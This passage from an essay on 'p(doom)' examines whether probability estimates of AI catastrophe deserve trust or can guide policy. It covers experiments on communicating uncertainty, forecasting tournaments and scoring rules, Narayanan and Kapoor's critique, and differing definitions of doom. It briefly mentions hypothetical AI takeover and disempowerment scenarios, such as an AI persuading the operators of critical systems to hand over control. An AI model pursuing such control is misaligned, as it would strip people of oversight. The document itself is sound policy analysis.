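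In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Another group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the estimate with a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted the number and its source.

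The table combines the four online experiments. Its unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between a group's average rating and the average among people who saw only the estimate, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Rating | Effect of adding a range | Effect of adding a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
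| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers noticed the range, but it reduced their trust in the number only a little and their trust in the source hardly at all. The verbal statement reduced trust more. On the BBC site, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent, and others also saw that it could lie between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

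*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26.

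A second study, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, is closer to p(doom) because some participants read a forecast. The forecast gave an average of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, and some readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. People generally thought the forecast more uncertain than a figure for the past week, but they trusted it no less, and the range made no significant difference to their trust. Admitting doubt did not increase trust in either study. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw future COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

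These results only indirectly support the idea that a p(doom) has borrowed authority. They suggest that people forgive doubt more easily when it is expressed as a range, so an expert who says "between 5 and 20 per cent" may have an advantage over one who says that the danger is real but uncertain. The width of the range may matter little. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people did not find the figure significantly more or less uncertain.

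But every participant in these experiments saw a number, and it was the kind that statisticians and epidemiologists publish. A direct test would compare how much readers believed three versions of the same warning about AI: one with a researcher's personal estimate of 10 per cent, one with a phrase such as "a serious possibility", and one with a survey median and a short account of the survey's method.

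### Scoring, track records and averages

Forecasting tournaments do use a public rule. Many use the squared penalty, which forecasters call the Brier score and which anyone can calculate from the forecasts and outcomes. From December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Index ran a tournament of 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the community's average score was 0.146 on the questions settled by then. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. A forecaster who was 82 per cent sure every time and right 82 per cent of the time would score roughly 0.146.

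An outsider can use that score without knowing any of the forecasters, so it works much as Porter's technologies of distance do. But the scoring rule applies only to grading forecasts against events. Forecasters can reach their answers however they like, whereas engineers had to follow the agencies' cost-benefit methods when they calculated a benefit.

Some tournaments now take human judgement out of the forecast itself. *Programming Prescience* (2026) reports interviews with 15 people who build forecasting bots for a quarterly competition. Human experts write the questions and specify what will count as each outcome, the bots must forecast without help, and the builders share $50,000 according to accuracy. This is about as mechanical as forecasting gets, but each builder designs a different bot, so two bots can follow their own instructions perfectly and still disagree, much as the Corps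 and the Bureau of Reclamation did over the Kings River.

The larger problem is that forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known, so forecasters cannot build a record on the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work), let alone on human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, and then giving more weight to the forecasters who do best. A good precedent is the tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which identified people who forecast much better than the baseline.

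A good record on short-term forecasts is evidence about a forecast of catastrophe only if both require the same skill, and no score can establish that. Forecasters have also struggled with short-term questions about AI. In an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They had considered results as high as the actual ones very unlikely.

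Averaging many forecasts limits the influence of any one person, but someone still has to choose which kind of average to use. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 1, 5 and 60 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the ordinary mean is 22 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds is about 8.5 per cent. To calculate it, each probability is divided by the probability that the catastrophe doesn't happen, which gives the odds. The three odds are then multiplied together, and the cube root of the result is converted back into a probability.

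Samotsvety, a forecasting group, used this last method in October 2024. Seven of its members estimated the chances that various dangers would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Where one forecaster had built a good model, the group reported that model's estimate instead. That may well be sensible, but the group had to judge which model was best and when to prefer it.

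### A close-knit community that uses numbers

Voters who hear a p(doom) are at a distance from the person who produced it. The puzzle is that AI safety researchers also exchange such numbers among themselves. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied these researchers and the communities around them in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed's summary for a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists the four sites of the analysis: online community-building through careers advice and web forums, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography based on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

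Ahmed and her colleagues treat forecasting as both a way to find things out and part of what holds the community together. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that its culture fuses moral convictions with claims about the world. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* says they also noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk coming to think alike. An ethnography of how people come to trust a forecast can't show whether the forecast is wrong.

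Transformer describes the field's social life similarly. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where friends, colleagues and partners often work in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

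Porter's argument helps explain why these probabilities are loose, but not why researchers use percentages at all, when "fairly likely" might do. Porter holds that private and tacit knowledge works best in tightly knit groups, which suggests that a community like this should have little need for numbers. Porter's physicists are close-knit too and still calculate, which lessens the conflict, but they can mostly do without formal procedure. So can researchers who swap p(doom)s over lunch, because they know which of their colleagues are careful and which like to shock.

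The insiders say they give numbers because a number makes a belief clear and open to correction. The point about clarity is well supported. Van der Bles and colleagues cite a large body of research which finds that people vary widely in how they understand words such as "likely" and "unlikely".

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a method in which experts connect a big question about AI risk to smaller questions whose answers should change their estimate. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. She sees a one-in-five chance of a certain warning sign by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 30 per cent if it appeared and lower it to 5 per cent if it didn't. Her figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. In 2030 a colleague can check whether she has changed her estimate as promised, which would be impossible if she had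 only called catastrophe "fairly likely". Numbers of this kind help colleagues argue about estimates and correct them, and would be useful even if no outsider distrusted anyone.

But the explanation assumes that people have a fairly definite belief to report. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. Those who saw the odds of other rare events as examples gave much lower estimates. AI researchers' estimates are probably steadier. Those in the survey who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher figures, which suggests that a few examples would not lower researchers' estimates drastically.

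Correction also depends on people sharing their reasons, and prizes can discourage that. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress attracted very few forecasts in its first round, so the organisers began to require at least three published comments from each participant. But anyone who shared an insight helped rivals for the $50,000 prize. One of the platform's ten best forecasters admitted to commenting less over time because "it's better for me not to share". *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that forecasters could share even less if prizes grow or the community becomes less tightly knit. Porter's account of societies of strangers suggests the same, since strangers would need a rule to make them share what acquaintances may share out of goodwill.

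Some people close to the field want stricter rules for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials and document their methods, so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor writing as Ajeya defends slow, public standards of evidence by comparing them with those of courts. Strict rules of evidence sometimes lead courts to the wrong verdict, but Ajeya doubts that justice would become fast and reliable if judges dropped the rules and made "Bayesian" judgements, simply adjusting the probability of guilt as evidence came in. Ajeya thinks the state would more likely gain more freedom to punish people it finds inconvenient.

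## Are the probabilities well enough founded to guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think governments should act on a p(doom) only if others can examine the evidence for it. In July 2024 they argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that no estimate in the policy debate met this standard. They object to basing public policy on such forecasts, but not to making them as academic work or to companies using them for private decisions.

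### The duty to give reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A legislator who relies on a forecaster's number must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply the explanation. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby owes no such explanation, because listeners can ignore the odds, whereas citizens can't ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on releasing AI models openly. The people and companies who benefit from open models could fairly ask what the estimate of danger is based on.

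Porter describes how powerful opponents forced the Corps of Engineers to explain its figures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials have a duty to explain their figures, even to citizens who have no power to make them do so.

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that people who want to dismiss the danger from AI need an exceptionally good case. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, points out that institutions set their standards according to which mistake would be worse. A criminal court would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one, so the prosecution has to prove its case. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. If AI might kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger would be by far the worse mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a footnote, instead put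 the burden of proof on the people who cite high estimates, because those people are the ones asking for restrictions.

The two sides have different decisions in mind. Price was answering a call in a *Nature* editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he does not defend any particular ban. His argument is strongest for research and monitoring, where a false alarm wastes some money, and weaker for a ban, which would take something from people who never agreed to the precaution even if the alarm were false.

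### Past cases and models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases or with a reliable model of how the event would come about. If she has neither, they say, she can only ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the result might vary by about 20 per cent depending on which drivers they count as similar. To estimate the risk of AI causing human extinction, researchers have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates from past cases differed more than a thousandfold, which supports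 their argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", notes that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but that a forecaster could also class it with failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event.

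A model can make up for missing cases when the process is purely physical. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones should occur. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. We have no comparable theory of technology or government. Some forecasters estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming that it would match the human brain's. That assumption is much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it does not address loss of control.

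Price thinks this difference, too, is one of degree. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986 after cold weather had damaged the seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. They had no large statistical trials to support them, and their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. Price argues that people who manage risks always have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when they can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing also has consequences. He admits that the comparison is weakened by the fact that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the thing whose failure they predicted,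 while nobody has yet designed the AI that people fear.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a short formula to correct for this. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

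P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Adding the roughly one-in-a-billion probability that the report is sound and the catastrophe still happens gives a total of just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

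A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another was written to use metric ones.

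Applied to AI, the formula makes the largest proportional change to the estimates of confident sceptics. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, but has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 5 per cent. The corrected figure is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5 per cent, roughly fifty times the original. If an argument instead puts the risk at 10 per cent, with the same chance of being wrong and a risk of 0.1 per cent if it is, the corrected figure is about 9 per cent. Allowing for error also lowers estimates close to 100 per cent.

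Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for such errors, but they argue that doing so requires a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. The one in ten and the 5 per cent in the last example are both guesses.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses a distinction from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes between *risk*, where people know the odds, as in roulette, and *uncertainty*, where the odds are unknown or don't exist. He applies it to the four survival stories that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out in *AI Survival Stories*. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each an even chance, which makes the probability of doom 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. But there may be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If she adds a fifth, catch-all story with an even chance, her answer halves to about 3.1 per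 cent. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories, each with an even chance, the answer becomes 0.5⁸, or 0.39 per cent, a sixteenfold fall from her first answer because her list got longer.

The estimate can also rise. People might use other AI systems to oversee a dangerous one, but only if they have given some AI safe goals, and in this calculation they have already failed to do that. If half of all oversight methods depend on such help, the chance that oversight works drops from a half to a quarter, and the probability of doom rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent.

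Grossi calls ignorance of the full list of possibilities *state-space uncertainty*, and ignorance of what one's own actions will lead to *option uncertainty*. For example, a failed attempt to ban AI research could leave people less able to control a system that somebody built anyway. He concludes that it is probably impossible to give a probability of doom, or even a range, without stating assumptions about the unknown possibilities. His figures vary so widely partly because he treats total ignorance as an even chance, a principle he admits is controversial. Someone with evidence about the four stories would not start by giving each a probability of one half, but she would still have to decide how to handle the stories missing from the list.

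### What judgement is worth

Without past cases or a model, forecasters have only what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is that the estimates vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less, and a quarter gave almost zero. The participants also wrote down their reasons, which struck Narayanan and Kapoor as speculation that anyone could have offered. For example, AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

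The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the same view in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026). Predictions vary widely, she writes, "because we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a more pessimistic group, which is hard to reconcile with being clueless.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote *p(doom)* partly to answer people who dismiss the danger because nobody can estimate it. He thinks they confuse what people can know with what can happen. Nobody can say how likely synthetic biology is to kill everyone, he argues, but people should still take precautions. Marcus is not especially worried about extinction himself, because he finds it hard to think of a realistic way for every human to die. He worries more about an incident that kills 1 per cent of the population.

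He took a similar position in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned the public about extinction. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called his account of the leading laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". The journalist who quoted him was much harsher about the percentages AI researchers were exchanging at the time, and saw no framework behind them.

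Marcus is right that a danger isn't necessarily small just because nobody can measure it. But that is no reason to prefer an estimate of 10 per cent to one of 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

### Two forecasters and a trillion questions

Forecasters might earn trust through their record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that for rare catastrophes no record could be long enough. It involves the Brier score and another scoring rule, the *logarithmic score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible logarithmic score is zero. Someone who gives an event a 1 per cent chance scores about −0.01 if it doesn't happen and about −4.6 if it does. Someone who gives it no chance scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later forecasts can make up for that.

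In a hypothetical comparison, two forecasters, F and G, each answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. Each has a different set, and the true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she gives 1 per cent to an event whose true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but they would have to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or around a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95 per cent chance that F had the better score.

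The numbers are so large because G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. On such a question, if the true probability is *p*, her expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (0.01 − *p*)², which is at most 0.0001. Averaged over all the questions, the gap is about 0.0000003. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so a trillion questions reduce it by a factor of a million, to about the size of the gap.

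Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers is too strong. They acknowledge that readers may quibble with their assumptions, and one of them matters a great deal. If F and G answered the same questions, luck would affect both in nearly the same way, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score. A test that contained only rare events would need far fewer. A forecaster who gives 1 per cent to each of a thousand unrelated one-in-a-million events should expect about ten to happen, but will almost certainly see none.

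So scoring forecasts of enough rare events can reveal the habit. But nobody has a thousand events that resemble AI extinction, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on earthquakes and coups could still be far off about AI. The lack of similar past cases is again the real obstacle, and it is the strongest part of the argument.

### The record on AI so far

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes, and the organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four concerned AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

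| What happened | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they count for less than four separate mistakes. But other evidence points the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters were the furthest off in Jacob Steinhardt's contests. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters did not.

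In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted these estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that experts forecast less well. The tournament results weaken that advice, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI questions.

The results bear on only part of the question of whether they also underestimated the chance of catastrophe. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, that highly capable AI becomes possible and affordable, from 65 per cent to certainty increases his total from about 5 per cent to about 8. The other premises are about incentives, control and how much damage follows, and an olympiad medal is little evidence about any of them. Faster progress could, however, leave less time for safety research, in which case some of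 the later premises would need higher probabilities too.

The forecasters greatly overestimated green technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how worried they were about long-term risks, and found no significant relationship. The record so far therefore gives no reason to trust worried forecasters over unworried ones. The record is also a weak test of skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The next group of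 questions will be settled in 2030.

Combining forecasts helped, as it usually does, and the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would work for AI extinction, because a median can't remove an error that most forecasters share. The results on the AI questions support this, although there most forecasters erred by underestimating AI.

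### Are the estimates inflated?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect estimates of extinction risk to share a bias toward exaggeration. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with colleagues who believe it too. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, where worry about AI is common. There is little new evidence that could change anyone's mind, so people may keep the views they started with.

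Narayanan and Kapoor add that the scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast that is too low far more than one that is too high, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose from the upper end of her range. If she thinks 0.01, 0.1 and 10 per cent are equally likely to be the right figure, the rules reward her for reporting the mean, about 3.4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, 0.1 per cent, may be closer to what people mean by a true belief.

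This part of the case is unconvincing, because the mean is the correct probability. If three urns hold black balls in those shares, a ball drawn from an urn picked at random will be black about 3.4 per cent of the time. A rule that rewards a forecaster for reporting that figure therefore does not inflate her estimate.

The points about who becomes a forecaster or an AI researcher are more plausible, but they only give reasons for estimates to be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons for estimates to be too low. They find these less persuasive, and also irrelevant because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Field found unfamiliarity with AI safety among the least worried experts, which may be one such reason. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

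### How good does a number have to be?

Price thinks that critics ask too much of these numbers. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it, which he sums up in his title as "Big bang, low bar". Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could destroy the species. By that standard, the dispute between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters hardly matters, since even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times that limit.

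*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a higher threshold and reaches a similar conclusion: a 1 per cent chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. The post leaves open what form the precautions should take.

Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, who would first decide how high p(doom) must be to change a decision. If every plausible estimate is on the same side of that threshold, a more precise estimate won't change the decision. For a modest research budget the threshold may be far below 1 per cent, and most of the tournament's estimates would exceed it, so rough numbers may be good enough. For a halt to AI development the threshold might be several per cent, and the estimates would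 fall on both sides of it, so they would not settle whether to halt.

A probability that clears a threshold still means nothing if it is baseless. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would react if the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. That would clear any threshold, but readers would rightly ask for evidence first. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a danger in multiplying uncertain probabilities by enormous losses. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, even a minuscule chance of it outweighs every other concern, much as Pascal argued that any chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from minuscule. The claimed probabilities are indeed that high, but the dispute is about whether they deserve belief.

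Defenders of forecasting also argue that policy decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. By expected cost, the precaution is worth buying if the risk is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on unstated numbers themselves. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which compares two probabilities without giving either. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident about the effect of restrictions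 if forecasts are so unreliable. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies should also do good if the risk is high.

An implied probability is no better founded than a stated one. The 0.2 per cent is only what a government would have to believe for its choice to make sense on cost alone, and the government may have other reasons, such as fairness to the people who would pay. But stating the figure would at least give citizens something to question, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor want from governments.

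### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

They have kept to their position on probabilities. Their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes what they think is the median outcome and deliberately attaches no probabilities to it. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and to prepare for catastrophes mainly by making society more resilient. In July 2026 Narayanan told the writer Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about", but that bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades.

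In early October 2026, with p(doom) in the news again, they republished the 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that today's estimates are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They also narrow their criticism to the worry that policymakers will assume that a p(doom) comes from a tested method, as most of the forecasts policymakers see do. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they think that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good; Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

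Their follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, describes the recent warnings of extinction as sincere but wrong, though it concedes more to the other side than the 2024 essay did. They agree that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility of AI agents taking over the internet, and they think this at least deserves study.

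Their main example of neglect is pandemics. A 2019 report from a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Pandemic forecasters can draw on past cases, which forecasters of AI extinction lack. Governments still did not prepare adequately before COVID-19, and afterwards they funded only a fraction of what was needed.

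## What does a probability of catastrophe leave out?

Even if nobody doubted the evidence for a p(doom) of 10 per cent, a government would still not know what kind of catastrophe might happen, or when. It also would not know which decisions the forecasters had taken for granted, or who stood to gain from those decisions.

### Different disasters under one name

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort large disasters by whether humanity could recover. They call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never again reach its full potential. Extinction is existential, but so is a permanent loss of control to AI or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and billions of people might be alive in either of the last two cases.

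Surveys define catastrophe differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's answers about an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition excludes a permanent AI takeover that kills no one. AI Impacts' main question includes such a takeover, as disempowerment, but excludes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and lets the rest recover.

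Takeover and extinction can also have very different probabilities. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, literal human extinction would be about 25 per cent likely. Someone who accepts his guess and puts the chance of a takeover at 40 per cent could give a p(doom) of 40 per cent if "doom" means takeover, or 10 per cent if it means only extinction following a takeover. One contributor to the forum discussion *Taboo P(doom)* considers a takeover that spares humanity, and perhaps shares some technology with it, much preferable to extinction.

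People can also disagree about what meets Carlsmith's test for an existential catastrophe, the loss of humanity's long-term potential. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post about the term's many meanings, suggests that this could include a future in which people never expand beyond the solar system, which few voters would call doom.

Another commenter on the same post imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take power away from people without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and says 90 per cent. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5 per cent and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks people will probably stay in control, when he thinks they will almost certainly lose it and that building AI is worth that loss. Because they define doom differently, their disagreement about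 what humanity should give up looks like a disagreement about what will happen.

Defining the event reduces ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. In the February 2026 summit survey, respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another wondered how much control most people have over their time now.

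### Two ways to reach 10 per cent

The LEAP panel made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median probability of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

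| AI progress up to 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | Disaster by 2050 | Disaster by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, though the same experts were estimating the same disaster. Quoting one of these numbers without its date and scenario leaves out most of what the experts were asked to consider.

A forecast that assumes some condition is *conditional*. An *unconditional* forecast also allows for the chance that the condition never comes about. If the catastrophe can happen only after somebody builds a certain kind of advanced AI, the two are connected by a simple formula, which makes the same separation as Carlsmith's first premise:

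P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

Maya thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone will build such a system, and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. Tom is certain that somebody will build it, but puts the chance of catastrophe at only 10 per cent. Maya's p(doom) is 0.2 × 0.5 and Tom's is 1.0 × 0.1, so both are 10 per cent. Out of 100 possible futures, Maya expects 80 in which nobody builds the system, 10 in which somebody builds it without catastrophe, and 10 in which catastrophe follows. Tom expects somebody to build it in all 100, with catastrophe in 10.

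| | Nobody builds it | Somebody builds it safely | Somebody builds it and catastrophe follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Tom | 0 | 90 | 10 |

A worldwide decision not to build the system would reduce both Maya's and Tom's probabilities of catastrophe to zero. Maya thinks the decision would make no difference in 80 of the 100 futures, and in the other 20 it would give up one safe system for every catastrophe it prevented. Tom thinks it would give up nine safe systems for every catastrophe. If safe systems would cure diseases or end poverty, Tom has a much stronger reason than Maya to oppose the decision.

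Suppose a company asks a regulator for permission to build the system. The regulator needs to know how likely a catastrophe is if it says yes. Maya puts that probability at 50 per cent and Tom puts it at 10 per cent. Maya's p(doom) understates the danger of saying yes by a factor of five, because it includes her belief that probably nobody will build the system.

Tom is certain that somebody will build the system, so he may think a ban is pointless and prefer to spend money on making the system safe. That could be sensible for a small charity. But a legislature that could stop the project can't use his certainty as a reason to allow it, because his certainty is partly a prediction about what the legislature will do.

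### Decisions treated as natural hazards

Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without predicting anyone's decisions. An AI catastrophe would result partly from decisions by particular companies and governments, so an accurate p(doom) has to include a guess about all of those decisions. For most people, who have almost no influence over an AI company, that estimate may describe their situation as well as a flood risk does.

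A forecast is much less useful to the people whose decisions it predicts. The median LEAP expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An investor could use that figure, but it would not help an official decide whether to impose such a restriction. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. The order did not meet the terms of the question, but it was the kind of decision that forecasts treat as an event to be predicted.

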